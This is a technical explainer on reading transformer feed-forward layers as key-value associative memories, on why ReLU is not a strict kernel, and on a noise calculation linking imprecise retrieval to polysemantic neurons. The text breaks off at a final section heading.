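# Feed-forward layers as memories with a ReLU kernel, and why their neurons respond to several unrelated concepts

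## What does it mean to call a feed-forward layer a memory?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network built from a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which carries information between positions in a text, and a feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately. The feed-forward layer consists of a linear map, an activation function (a fixed non-linear function applied to each coordinate separately), and a second linear map. Since 2017, several groups of researchers have interpreted this layer as a memory in a fairly literal sense. It compares its input with a list of stored patterns and returns a mixture of the vectors stored with the patterns that match.

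In *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) extended this reading by treating the activation function as a kernel, a function that scores how similar two vectors are. They calculated that ReLU, the standard choice, retrieves less precisely than the exponential inside attention, and conjectured that this imprecision encourages individual neurons to respond to several unrelated concepts. Such neurons have long made it hard to understand what a model is computing. The conjecture depends on reading the feed-forward layer as a memory, which combines simple, undisputed algebra with an empirical claim about trained models.

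### One neuron, one key, one value

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each position by a vector of d numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, with d set to 512 and 2,048 hidden units in each feed-forward layer. Each block has an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, and both add their output to the incoming vector rather than replacing it. A feed-forward layer usually has 4d hidden units, so its two matrices contain 8d² weights. The attention layer has 4d², so two thirds of the block's weights are in the feed-forward layer.

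Take hidden unit number i. It has d input weights, which form a vector k_i, and d output weights, which form a vector v_i. Write x for the input at one position. Leaving out the constant offsets (biases), as most papers on the subject do, the whole layer is

FFN(x) = Σ_i v_i ReLU(k_i·x), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

The dot product k_i·x is large when the input points the same way as k_i. ReLU keeps positive dot products and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which sets how much of v_i goes into the output. So k_i is a key and v_i is a value, and a neuron is one hidden unit with its key and value. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting language models, defines a neuron as this pair of weight vectors.

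Suppose a layer has three neurons, with keys k_1 = (1, 0), k_2 = (0, 1) and k_3 = (−1, 1), and values v_1 = (1, 2), v_2 = (3, 0) and v_3 = (−4, 5). For the input x = (2, 1), the dot products with the keys are 2, 1 and −1. ReLU turns these into 2, 1 and 0, so the third neuron contributes nothing and the output is 2·(1, 2) + 1·(3, 0) = (5, 4). For the input x = (−1, 2), the dot products are −1, 2 and 3, so the first neuron contributes nothing and the output is 2·(3, 0) + 3·(−4, 5) = (−6, 15).

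### The older memory inside the formula

An associative memory is a store that returns a value when given a key, or something close to the key. Zhong and colleagues use the example of a traveller who has seen the Eiffel Tower and thinks of it on hearing "Paris". The standard mathematical version goes back to two papers of the same year. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, stored pairs of vectors by adding up their products in a single matrix. Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, arrived at much the same rule from biology, with connections between nerve cells that change in proportion to the product of the activity on either side. In present notation the matrix is

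S = Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ,

where v_i k_iᵀ is the table of all products of an entry of v_i with an entry of k_i. Recall is multiplication: present x, read off Sx. If x happens to be one of the stored keys, say k_j, the result splits in two:

S k_j = v_j (k_j·k_j) + Σ_{i≠j} v_i (k_i·k_j).

The term in v_j is the wanted value, up to scale. The sum is interference, the unwanted response caused by the overlap between k_j and the other keys. Suppose the store holds the value (1, 2) under the key (1, 0) and the value (3, 0) under the key (0.6, 0.8). The keys have length 1 and overlap by 0.6. Querying with (1, 0) returns (1, 2) + 0.6·(3, 0) = (2.8, 2) instead of (1, 2). Recall is exact when the keys are perpendicular to one another, but a space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions. Storing more than d pairs therefore generally causes some interference, and Zhong and colleagues set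 out to calculate how much.

A feed-forward layer is this memory with ReLU applied to the matches. For a given input, removing every neuron whose match is negative leaves an ordinary associative memory that gives the same output as the layer. In the three-neuron layer with x = (2, 1), the remaining pairs form the matrix v_1k_1ᵀ + v_2k_2ᵀ, which has rows (1, 3) and (2, 0), and multiplying it by x gives (5, 4) again. A different input can leave a different set of pairs.

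The key-value reading of a feed-forward layer is easy to confuse with another claim that treats neural network weights as a memory. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) revived a result from the 1960s about any single linear layer trained by gradient descent. The layer's weight matrix equals its starting value plus a sum of outer products, in which the training inputs are the keys and the error signals are the values. On that account, each of the two matrices in a feed-forward layer is by itself a record of the entire training run. The key-value reading instead treats the two matrices together as one memory, with one key-value pair per neuron, a few thousand in all.

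### The same formula in attention

Attention also returns a weighted sum of values:

Attention(x) = Σ_i a_i v_i, with a_i = exp(k_i·x/√d) / Σ_j exp(k_j·x/√d).

Here x is the query, a vector that the layer computes from the current position, and d is the width of the vectors it compares. The fraction, known as softmax, makes all the weights positive and scales them to add up to 1. For the matches 2, 1 and −1, ignoring the factor √d, softmax gives weights of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, whereas ReLU gave 2, 1 and 0. The third value, which ReLU excluded, now contributes a little, and the output is roughly (1.34, 1.59).

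The larger difference is where the pairs come from. An attention layer computes its keys and values from the tokens in the current context, and they last only while the model is processing that text. A feed-forward layer's keys and values are weights learned in training, and they stay the same for every text the model reads afterwards. For example, Zhong and colleagues say that attention would hold the name of a person the prompt has just introduced, while a feed-forward layer would hold the name of a celebrity.

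If the layer is a list of key-value pairs, it should be possible to add new ones. *Locas* (Lu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this while the model is running. For plain ReLU layers, it adds a neuron for each token worth remembering, in an additional layer alongside the original. The neuron's key is the layer's input at that token, rescaled, and its value is the direction in which the output would have to move to make the token more probable. Most recent open models, including LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral, use a gated layer, which multiplies each neuron's activation by another function of the input. For these models, *Locas* copies existing keys, sets the new values to zero and then trains them.

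### Who saw the resemblance

The idea dates back to the paper that introduced the transformer. An appendix to the June 2017 version of "Attention Is All You Need" compares the formulas for the attention and feed-forward layers, and describes the feed-forward layer as attention with trainable parameters as keys and values and ReLU in place of softmax. Vaswani and colleagues also replaced the feed-forward layers with attention over such parameters and got similar translation scores.

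In *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (2019), Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues at Facebook built an architecture on this resemblance. They noted that a feed-forward layer becomes attention over a fixed list if softmax replaces ReLU and the biases are dropped. They then removed the feed-forward layers and gave each attention layer a set of trained key-value pairs, called "persistent vectors". A single softmax weights these pairs together with the pairs from the context.

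On enwik8, a test of predicting Wikipedia text character by character, the large version of the merged design reached 0.98 bits per character (lower is better) with 114 million parameters. A transformer with ordinary feed-forward layers and the same adjustable attention span needed 209 million for the same score. On text8, a similar test, the merged design scored slightly worse, 1.08 against 1.07, again at about half the size. At the word level, it reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 20.6, against 24.0 for a Transformer-XL of comparable size. The Transformer-XL lacked the adjustable attention span, however, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the persistent vectors. The model did poorly without any persistent vectors, and putting softmax into otherwise ordinary feed-forward layers did not match the merged design.

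The experiment shows that an explicit memory can do a feed-forward layer's job, but it doesn't show what an ordinary feed-forward layer contains after training. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) began with that question and popularized the view that these layers are memories. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, still lists this view first among the hypotheses about where such models store knowledge.

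### What Geva and colleagues found

The model was a 16-layer transformer trained on WikiText-103, about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. It had d = 1,024 and 4,096 neurons per layer, which makes 65,536 keys. Geva and colleagues drew ten keys at random from each layer, 160 in total. For each key, they computed ReLU(k_i·x) at every prefix of every sentence in the training set. (The sentence "I love dogs" has the prefixes "I", "I love" and "I love dogs".) An annotator, a graduate student in language processing, then read the 25 prefixes with the highest match and looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of them. The annotator described each pattern and marked it as shallow, such as a shared last word, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

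The annotators found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern, depending on the layer. One key in the first layer responded to prefixes that end in "substitutes", one in the sixth to military sentences that end in "base" or "bases", and one in the last to text about television shows. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic patterns dominated layers 10 to 16. A check on 1,600 further keys was consistent with this. Deleting the last token of a prefix changed how well it matched the key more than deleting the first did, and the last token had less effect in the upper layers.

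A key's patterns can overlap, so 3.6 patterns are not 3.6 unrelated concepts. The one key that the paper prints in full, from layer 5, has two patterns, "ends with the word *press*" and "has to do with the press or news". These overlap, although some of the prefixes are about players pressing buttons in video games, which has little to do with newspapers.

In the 2020 study, a pattern had to appear in only three of 25 prefixes to count, and the annotators saw only the strongest matches. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a stricter test to a newer model, Google's Gemma-2-2B. One annotator read the ten texts that activated each of 50 neurons most strongly and judged whether the neuron had a clear pattern. Eight neurons responded to a concept, six to something superficial such as a particular word,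 and 36 to nothing the annotator could identify. The researchers also scored how well a language model could describe a neuron in words and then predict when it would be active. The neurons averaged 0.71, compared with 0.68 for those of a network with random weights. In the larger Llama-3.1-8B the gap was wider, 0.75 against 0.66. A recognisable theme among the top examples is therefore weaker evidence of a stored pattern than it seemed in 2020.

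To interpret the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each v_i by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into next-word scores, which gives a ranking of the vocabulary. They then checked whether the top-ranked word was the one that followed in the training example that most strongly activated the corresponding key. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was, but from layer 11 the rate of agreement rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. Of the 100 values with the most confident predictions, 97 were in the upper layers, and 46 agreed with at least one of their key's top 50 examples. The clearest cases resemble entries in a dictionary of phrases. One value in layer 15 ranks "part" first, and 92% of its key's top examples continue with that word, as in "owing in large part".

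The link between key and value is real but sparse. The test finds no agreement for more than nine in ten upper-layer neurons. The test is strict because it counts only one word and one example, and the paper suggests that lower-layer values may use a representation that the final matrix does not decode. Even so, only a minority of neurons fit the description in which the key is a phrase and the value is its next word.

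A feed-forward layer adds up many partial matches rather than returning a single record, which is why interference is a natural concern. On 4,000 prefixes that the model had not trained on, between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer were active at once, or hundreds to a couple of thousand. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any single value in it. When a value did match the layer's overall output, the word was often a very common one such as "the" or "of". Similarly, when a feed-forward layer changed the model's top prediction, the new prediction was usually a third word, different from both the previous prediction and the layer's own top word.

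### Why anyone looks at single neurons

Geva and colleagues assumed that it makes sense to inspect individual neurons. It does because of the activation function. Without one, the layer's output would be Sx, and many different lists of keys and values add up to the same S. For example, we could rotate the hidden coordinates after the first linear map and rotate them back before the second. This would change every neuron's weights but not the output, so there would be no fact about which key-value pairs the layer stores.

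ReLU rules this out because it acts on each coordinate separately. Suppose two neurons have matches of 2 and −1. ReLU turns (2, −1) into (2, 0). If we first rotate (2, −1) by a quarter turn to (1, 2), ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives (2, −1), so the rotated layer computes something different. Almost the only changes that preserve the layer's output are reordering the neurons and lengthening a key while shortening its value by the same factor. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call coordinates singled out in this way a privileged basis. Such a basis encourages features, the properties of the input that the network represents, to line up with single neurons during training, though they stress that it doesn't guarantee this.

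Features often do not line up with individual neurons. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, and a monosemantic neuron responds to one. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Superposition means representing more features than there are neurons or dimensions, using directions that overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature with strength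 1 adds 0.31 to each neighbour and −0.81 to each of the two far ones. ReLU sets the negative values to zero. The 0.31 is the same kind of interference as in the matrix S, and it does little harm as long as two features seldom occur together.

Polysemanticity is a property of neurons, and superposition is a proposed explanation for some of it. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) therefore distinguishes the two. Elhage and colleagues point out that superposition can also occur where there are no neurons, as in word vectors.

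Researchers train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to try to separate overlapping features. It maps a model's activation vector through a ReLU to a much longer list of numbers, one for each feature, then maps the list back to the original vector. A penalty during training keeps most of the numbers at zero, so only a few features are active at once. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied one to a transformer with a single block, expanding 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, according to Anthropic's summary of the paper. Ye and colleagues observe that a sparse autoencoder has the same form as the feed-forward layer it is meant to explain, with a key and a value for each feature. In their blind reading of Gemma-2-2B, it did no better than the layer's own neurons. The annotator found no clear pattern in 35 of 50 autoencoder features,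 compared with 36 of the 50 neurons.

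## In what sense is ReLU a kernel?

The linear memory S returns each value in proportion to the dot product between its key and the input, so overlapping keys interfere. One remedy is to transform the keys and the input before comparing them, so that partial overlaps shrink relative to full matches. A kernel computes the result of this comparison without computing the transformed vectors. Attention fits this description apart from its normalisation, but the feed-forward layer fits only part of it.

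### Kernels and feature maps

Let φ be a function that maps each vector to another, usually much longer, vector. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning*, define a kernel as a similarity score of the form

κ(x, y) = φ(x)·φ(y),

and call φ its feature map. To build a memory from κ, store φ(k_i) instead of k_i and query with φ(x) instead of x:

S = Σ_i v_i φ(k_i)ᵀ, so Sφ(x) = Σ_i v_i (φ(k_i)·φ(x)) = Σ_i v_i κ(k_i, x).

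The memory is still a single matrix acting on a single vector, but we can compute its output from the scores κ(k_i, x) without writing out φ.

A simple example is κ(x, y) = (x·y)², which in two dimensions has the feature map φ(x) = (x_1², x_1x_2, x_2x_1, x_2²). In the earlier store of two pairs, squaring reduces the overlap between the keys from 0.6 to 0.36. Querying with (1, 0) then returns (1, 2) + 0.36·(3, 0) = (2.08, 2), which is closer to the stored value (1, 2) than the linear memory's (2.8, 2).

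The exponential in attention has an infinitely long feature map. Since exp(z) = 1 + z + z²/2! + z³/3! + …, the map is

φ(x) = (1, x, x⊗x/√2!, x⊗x⊗x/√3!, …),

where x⊗x lists all products of two entries of x, x⊗x⊗x all products of three, and so on. The dot product of the m-th blocks of φ(x) and φ(y) is (x·y)^m/m!, and the blocks add up to exp(x·y). (To include attention's factor of √d, divide each vector by the fourth root of d first.) With d = 512, the block of triple products alone has 134 million entries. Zhong and colleagues use this map to write attention, without its denominator, as a linear memory. In their experiments, limited numerical precision cut the series off at around the seventh or eighth order.

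The paper then compares the sum Σ_i v_i κ(k_i, x) with the feed-forward layer, Σ_i v_i ReLU(k_i·x). The two match term by term if κ(x, y) = max(0, x·y), which the paper calls the ReLU kernel. It writes out φ for the exponential kernel, but no φ exists for the ReLU kernel.

### Four vectors that rule out a feature map

Hofmann and colleagues give a test for whether a symmetric score has a feature map. Choose any finite set of vectors x_1, …, x_n and put their scores in a table, the Gram matrix. A feature map exists if and only if, for every such set and every choice of numbers c_1, …, c_n,

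Σ_{i,j} c_i c_j κ(x_i, x_j) ≥ 0.

Any kernel with a feature map meets this condition, because the sum is then the squared length of the vector Σ_i c_i φ(x_i), which cannot be negative. An equivalent condition is that no Gram matrix of the kernel has a negative eigenvalue. *Notes on Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (2025) states the same criterion but uses the term "positive semidefinite" where Hofmann and colleagues write "positive definite".

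Now take four vectors of length 1 in a plane, at angles of 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. Their ReLU scores are:

| | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.707 | 0 | 0 |
| 45° | 0.707 | 1 | 0.707 | 0 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.707 | 1 | 0.707 |
| 135° | 0 | 0 | 0.707 | 1 |

The eigenvalues of this table are about 2.144, 1.437, 0.563 and −0.144. The last is negative, so ReLU fails the test. We can also check this without eigenvalues, using the numbers 1, −1, 1 and −1. If φ existed, the vector φ(x_1) − φ(x_2) + φ(x_3) − φ(x_4) would have a squared length of 4 − 6·0.707 ≈ −0.24, but a squared length can't be negative.

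With the ordinary dot product, the same combination has a squared length of 1.17. The table of dot products differs from the one above only for the vectors at 0° and 135°, whose dot product is −0.707. ReLU replaces that number with zero, and after this one change, no set of vectors in any space has these scores as its dot products. Every space of two or more dimensions contains vectors at these angles, so the failure applies to feed-forward layers of any realistic width.

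Hofmann and colleagues also report that a score that depends only on the dot product x·y is a kernel in spaces of every dimension only if it is a power series in x·y with no negative coefficients. The exponential meets this condition because its coefficients are 1/m!. ReLU has a kink at zero, so it has no such series.

Others have used "kernel" more loosely. Wright and Gonzalez (2021), in *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines*, treat attention as a kernel method whose kernel is asymmetric and fails the Gram test. This is consistent with the feature map above, because the exponential is a strict kernel when it compares a query vector with a key vector, while their kernel compares two tokens. Attention computes queries and keys from tokens with two different matrices, so the score for two tokens changes when they swap places.

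### What the missing feature map costs

The weighted sum Σ_i v_i max(0, k_i·x) describes the layer correctly whether or not max(0, k_i·x) is a strict kernel. The formula Zhong and colleagues use for retrieval noise also depends only on the scores, so it still applies if ReLU is not a strict kernel.

The ReLU memory can't be written in the form Sφ(x), in which one map φ transforms both keys and inputs. ReLU therefore has no higher-dimensional space where vectors become easier to tell apart, which is an intuition Zhong and colleagues offer for why kernels help. It improves on the linear memory by removing the negative matches.

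The layer does contain a matrix that acts on a transformed input. The second linear map multiplies h(x), the list of activations ReLU(k_1·x), …, ReLU(k_N·x), by a matrix whose columns are the values. But this matrix pairs each value with a neuron's position in the list, not with the transformed key h(k_i). In the earlier three-neuron layer, with keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), presenting the second key gives h(k_2) = (0, 1, 1). The vector (0, 1, 0) would retrieve the second value alone, but h(k_2) also has a 1 in the third position, so the layer outputs the sum of the second and third values.

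### The arc-cosine kernel

People also use the name "ReLU kernel" for the dot product h(x)·h(y), which measures how similarly the whole layer responds to two inputs x and y. This function is a kernel in the strict sense. It passes the Gram test for any set of keys because h is its feature map.

Cho and Saul (2009), in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, worked out what this becomes when the layer is infinitely wide and its input weights are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. As N grows, (2/N) h(x)·h(y) approaches the arc-cosine kernel,

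κ(x, y) = (1/π) |x| |y| (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ),

where θ is the angle between x and y in radians. For vectors of length 1 at angles of 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° to each other, it gives 1, 0.755, 0.318 and 0.048. The Gram matrix for the four test vectors now has a smallest eigenvalue of about 0.036, so it passes. Perpendicular inputs score 0.318 instead of zero because a quarter of the random neurons are active on both.

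The score max(0, k·x) describes one neuron's response to an input, based on comparing that input with the neuron's key. The arc-cosine kernel compares two inputs and describes the average behaviour of a very large random layer. Cho and Saul used it in support vector machines, classifiers that use a kernel to compare a new example with stored training examples. Their results don't directly show whether a single neuron's key retrieves its value cleanly. The kernel's formula also assumes random keys, which training changes.

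### An older route from memory to ReLU

Before Zhong and colleagues, researchers had linked ReLU to associative memory without a feature map. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, started from the Hopfield network, a memory that completes a damaged pattern by changing its coordinates step by step to lower a quantity called the energy. They considered energies of the form

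E(x) = −Σ_i F(k_i·x),

where the k_i are the stored patterns. The classical network has F(z) = z². It can reliably store about 0.14d random patterns, where d is the number of coordinates. With F(z) = z^n, the limit grows in proportion to d^(n−1), because a higher power makes a full match stand out more from partial ones. In a simulation with 2,000 random patterns of 100 coordinates, the network failed to recover them at n = 2 and n = 3, but mostly succeeded at n = 4. A version that sets F to zero for negative matches behaved similarly.

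To connect this with a feed-forward network, suppose each stored pattern consists of an image and a label. The image coordinates are fixed, and the network updates the label coordinates once. Raising one label coordinate from −ε to ε changes the energy term of pattern i by approximately

−2ε · (that coordinate of the stored label) · F′(k_i·x),

where k_i is now the image part of the pattern, x is the new image and F′ is the derivative of F. Summing over the patterns gives Σ_i v_i F′(k_i·x), with the stored label as v_i. This is a feed-forward layer whose activation function is F′, and Krotov and Hopfield pass the result through a final squashing function. If F(z) is z² for positive z and zero otherwise, F′ is ReLU up to a factor of 2. Without the cut at zero, F′ is linear, which gives back the matrix memory S. The cube gives a squared ReLU, and higher powers give still sharper functions.

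Krotov and Hopfield then trained such networks, with 2,000 hidden units each, to recognise handwritten digits. At n = 2 and n = 3, the learned keys looked like fragments that could help to recognise several digits. At n = 30, most looked like whole digits or large parts of them. The output weights showed that most units supported three to five of the ten digits at small n, while more than 40% supported only one at n = 30. In over 8,000 of 10,000 test images at n = 30, every other unit contributed less than 90% as much as the largest contributor.

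A sharper function went with more specialised units, which resembles what Zhong and colleagues conjectured nine years earlier. But a unit that supports several digits need not be polysemantic in the sense of responding to unrelated concepts. A curve that occurs in 3, 8 and 9 is a single feature shared by those digits, whereas academic citations and Korean text have no such feature in common. The experiment shows a shift from parts of digits to whole digits, which is weaker evidence about unrelated concepts.

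Sharper functions improved the classifier only up to a point. With n = 3, it had slightly lower test error on average than with n = 2 and reached 2% error sooner. Iatropoulos, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *Kernel Memory Networks*, note that error rose again at high powers such as 20. They attribute this to overfitting, since a kernel of high degree is flexible enough to fit chance patterns in the training set.

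Iatropoulos and colleagues put these memories and strict kernels into one framework. They asked which weights let a network recall all its patterns while tolerating as much noise as possible. These weights come from a support vector machine for each output coordinate. Its output can be written explicitly in terms of the feature map φ, or using only the kernel scores κ(k_i, x). In the kernel form, any kernel that depends only on the dot product becomes the activation function of a two-layer network. Krotov and Hopfield's networks are the special case in which the activation is F′ and every stored pattern has equal weight.

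Every strict kernel of the dot product yields an activation function, but not every activation function is such a kernel. ReLU has the kernel form but no feature map φ. The proof of maximal noise tolerance relies on φ, so it does not carry over to ReLU.

### Memories with ReLU in the energy

Several recent papers describe memories with a "ReLU" energy, which sounds like the feed-forward layer but isn't quite the same. Hoover, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy*, gave each stored pattern k_i the score

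max(0, 1 − β|x − k_i|²/2),

where β sets how quickly the score falls with distance. The energy is minus the logarithm of the sum of these scores, divided by β. They took the shape from density estimation, where "kernel" has yet another meaning: a bump that statisticians place on every data point, so that the bumps add up to an estimate of the probability density. Such a bump has to be symmetric and non-negative with an area of 1, but it needs no feature map. The Epanechnikov bump, max(0, 1 − z²) up to scale, gives the lowest expected error. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) points out that each standard bump yields an energy function of its own.

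For vectors of length 1, |x − k|² equals 2 − 2x·k, so the Epanechnikov score becomes max(0, βx·k − (β − 1)). At β = 1 this is max(0, x·k), so the table of four vectors also shows that the Epanechnikov score is not a strict kernel. At β = 2 the score is max(0, 2x·k − 1), which is positive only for inputs within 60° of the key. In a feed-forward layer, this second score would be a ReLU neuron with a negative bias.

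Here ReLU is instead F, the function inside the energy. By Krotov and Hopfield's rule, the activation is the derivative of F, a step function that gives equal weight to every pattern within range. If only one pattern is within range, the network settles exactly on it. Hoover and colleagues prove that such a memory can store a number of patterns that grows exponentially with d and retrieve each one exactly. It can also have extra resting points where the ranges of several patterns overlap. The usual exponential energy cannot have both exact recall and these extra resting points.

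*Geometric Entropy and Retrieval Phase Transitions in Continuous Dense Associative Memory* (Petrova, Polyachenko and State, 2026) studies how random noise affects retrieval in a network that stores e^(αd) random patterns, for large d. With the exponential energy, enough noise destroys retrieval at every load α. With the ReLU energy, retrieval withstands any amount of noise as long as α is below ½(1 − 1/b)², where b is a rescaled β. Below that load, no unrelated pattern comes within range.

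The threshold is 0.125 at b = 2 and zero at b = 1, where the score is the plain ReLU match. The protection therefore comes from cutting off weak positive matches, whereas ReLU without a bias cuts off only negative ones. These results suggest that the biases that the memory interpretation usually leaves out could matter, though they don't show that an ordinary feed-forward layer retrieves precisely.

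### GELU and SiLU

Many transformers use smooth variants of ReLU. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. SiLU, also called Swish, multiplies z by 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Both approach z for large positive matches and zero for large negative ones. In between, they dip below zero, with minimums of about −0.17 for GELU at z = −0.75 and −0.28 for SiLU at z = −1.28.

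With GELU or SiLU, a slightly mismatched neuron therefore subtracts some of its value from the output. In the three-neuron layer with x = (2, 1), the matches are 2, 1 and −1. ReLU gives the output (5, 4), GELU gives about (5.11, 3.12) and SiLU about (5.03, 2.18). Most of the change comes from the third neuron, whose score ReLU sets to zero. The GELU and SiLU scores also don't always rise with similarity, since a match of −1 scores lower than one of −5.

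Neither function is a strict kernel. For long vectors their scores are close to those of ReLU, so the same four directions serve as a counterexample. If each vector has a squared length of 10, the alternating combination gives about −2.4 for both functions. Zhong and colleagues do not analyse SiLU separately because they say it behaves like ReLU. Krotov and Hopfield's argument supports this for large matches, since they expect activation functions with the same growth at large z to have similar computational properties. Their argument does not cover matches near zero, where the functions differ most.

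### A sum instead of an average

Unlike a feed-forward layer, attention divides its scores by their total, so its output is a weighted average of the values, as Irie and Gershman (2025) explain in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*. In *Associative Memory as the Core of Intelligence in Technology and Evolution*, Poggio (2026) equates this average with the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a standard kernel average in statistics. He describes the feed-forward layer as an unnormalised sum of kernel scores around learned centres. His kernels depend on distance rather than the dot product, so the comparison is exact for ReLU only when the vectors have fixed length.

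The missing division matters most when no key matches the input. For x = (−1, −2), the three keys give matches of −1, −2 and −1. ReLU turns them all into zero, so the layer returns (0, 0). Because a transformer adds the layer's output to the incoming vector, the vector passes through unchanged. Softmax gives the same matches weights of about 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42, and returns (−0.80, 2.96), an average of three values whose keys don't match the input. Iatropoulos and colleagues found a similar contrast between their own unnormalised memory and a softmax memory. When the input is far from every stored pattern, their memory can return zero, which they call an "agnostic" response, while the softmax memory at its sharpest setting always settles on a stored pattern.

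The two layers also respond differently to the length of the input vector. Doubling x = (2, 1) doubles every ReLU activation, so the output grows from (5, 4) to (10, 8) and keeps the same proportions. With softmax, doubling x raises the largest weight from 0.71 to 0.88, which makes attention more selective.

Zhong and colleagues regard normalisation mainly as an aid to stable training. They leave it out of their noise calculation because dividing all the scores by the same number does not change the ratio of the wanted part to the unwanted part. But normalisation also makes each weight depend on all the scores. Adding a key-value pair to an attention layer therefore lowers the weight of every other pair, whereas adding a neuron to a feed-forward layer leaves the other activations unchanged, because each ReLU activation depends only on the input and that neuron's own key.

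## How precisely does a ReLU memory retrieve?

The unwanted part of a feed-forward layer's output is a sum with one term for each mismatched neuron. Zhong and colleagues calculated its size relative to the wanted value. For a layer of ordinary proportions, their formula gives twice as much noise as signal. The algebra is sound, but it assumes random weights and no biases. The formula also measures the error in the whole output vector, whereas a language model often only has to pick the right item from a list.

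### Deriving the formula

Suppose a memory holds N pairs and the query is one of the stored keys, k_i. As in the linear memory, the output splits into the wanted value and interference:

v_i κ(k_i, k_i) + Σ_{j≠i} v_j κ(k_j, k_i).

The inverse signal-to-noise ratio is the expected value of |r|²/(c²|v_i|²), where c is κ(k_i, k_i) and r is the noise (the sum). A lower value means more precise retrieval.

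Zhong and colleagues assume that every entry of every key and value is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. Expanding |r|² gives a term with v_j·v_l for every two mismatched neurons j and l. When j and l differ, their values point in unrelated random directions, so the term averages to zero. That leaves N − 1 terms of the form |v_j|² κ(k_j, k_i)². All the values have about the same length, which cancels, and for large N the difference between N − 1 and N doesn't matter. The result is

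inverse signal-to-noise ratio = N · E[κ(k_j, k_i)²] / κ(k_i, k_i)².

To use the formula, we need to know how strongly a random key k_j matches k_i. The dot product k_j·k_i follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance |k_i|², which is close to d. The dot product of k_i with itself is also |k_i|². A wrong key therefore typically scores around √d, positive or negative, and the right key scores about d.

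For the linear memory, the mean squared mismatch is d and the squared match is d², so the ratio is N/d. The mismatches are distributed symmetrically around zero, so ReLU sets half of them to zero. This halves their mean square and reduces the ratio to N/(2d).

The exponential kernel is exp(x·k/τ), where the temperature τ controls how sharply it separates strong matches from weak ones. For a normal variable X with mean zero and variance d, the mean of exp(aX) is exp(a²d/2). The squared kernel is exp(2x·k/τ), so a is 2/τ and the mean squared mismatch is exp(2d/τ²). The squared match is exp(2d/τ). The ratio, N times the mean squared mismatch divided by the squared match, is therefore N/exp(2(τ − 1)d/τ²).

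### Values for a layer the size of GPT-2 small's

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has d = 768 and N = 3,072 neurons per layer. It uses GELU and biases, so its dimensions are only an example of a typical size. At this size, the linear memory's ratio is 3,072/768 = 4, and the ReLU memory's is 2.

We can check the ReLU figure by counting. About 1,536 of the wrong keys have a positive match, with a mean square of 768. The squares of these matches add up to about 1.18 million, compared with 768² ≈ 0.59 million for the right key. By this formula, an ordinary layer returns more noise than signal when retrieving a single stored pair. The cosine between its output and the wanted value (their dot product divided by the product of their lengths) is about 0.58, where 1 would be perfect recall.

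With attention's usual temperature, τ = √d, the exponential gives about 2×10⁻²⁰ for keys of typical length and about 6×10⁻¹⁹ when averaged over the keys' random lengths. Both are negligible. Zhong and colleagues compare the kernels by the width a memory needs, which grows in proportion to N for the linear kernel but only as the square of log N for the exponential. For 3,072 pairs, by these formulas, noise equals signal at a width of 3,072 for the linear memory, 1,536 for ReLU and about 25 for the exponential. Zhong and colleagues base their conjecture about polysemantic neurons on this gap.

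But the exponential's precision, unlike ReLU's, depends on the scale of the vectors. If we shrink all the keys and queries to length 1 and leave τ at √d, every exponential score is close to 1. The ratio then rises to about 2,900, far worse than the linear memory's 4. ReLU still gives 2, because rescaling changes its matches and mismatches by the same factor. The comparison therefore uses an exponential that is already set to be very sharp.

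Zhong and colleagues report no direct measurement of noise in a feed-forward layer. Their closest experiment used a new attention architecture that had to track elements as they swapped places. With a plain dot product in 128 dimensions, performance fell severely as the number of elements grew from 128 to 256 to 512. That fits the formula for the linear kernel, but the experiment compared the plain dot product with a rounded one, not with ReLU.

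### Squaring the activation or adding a bias

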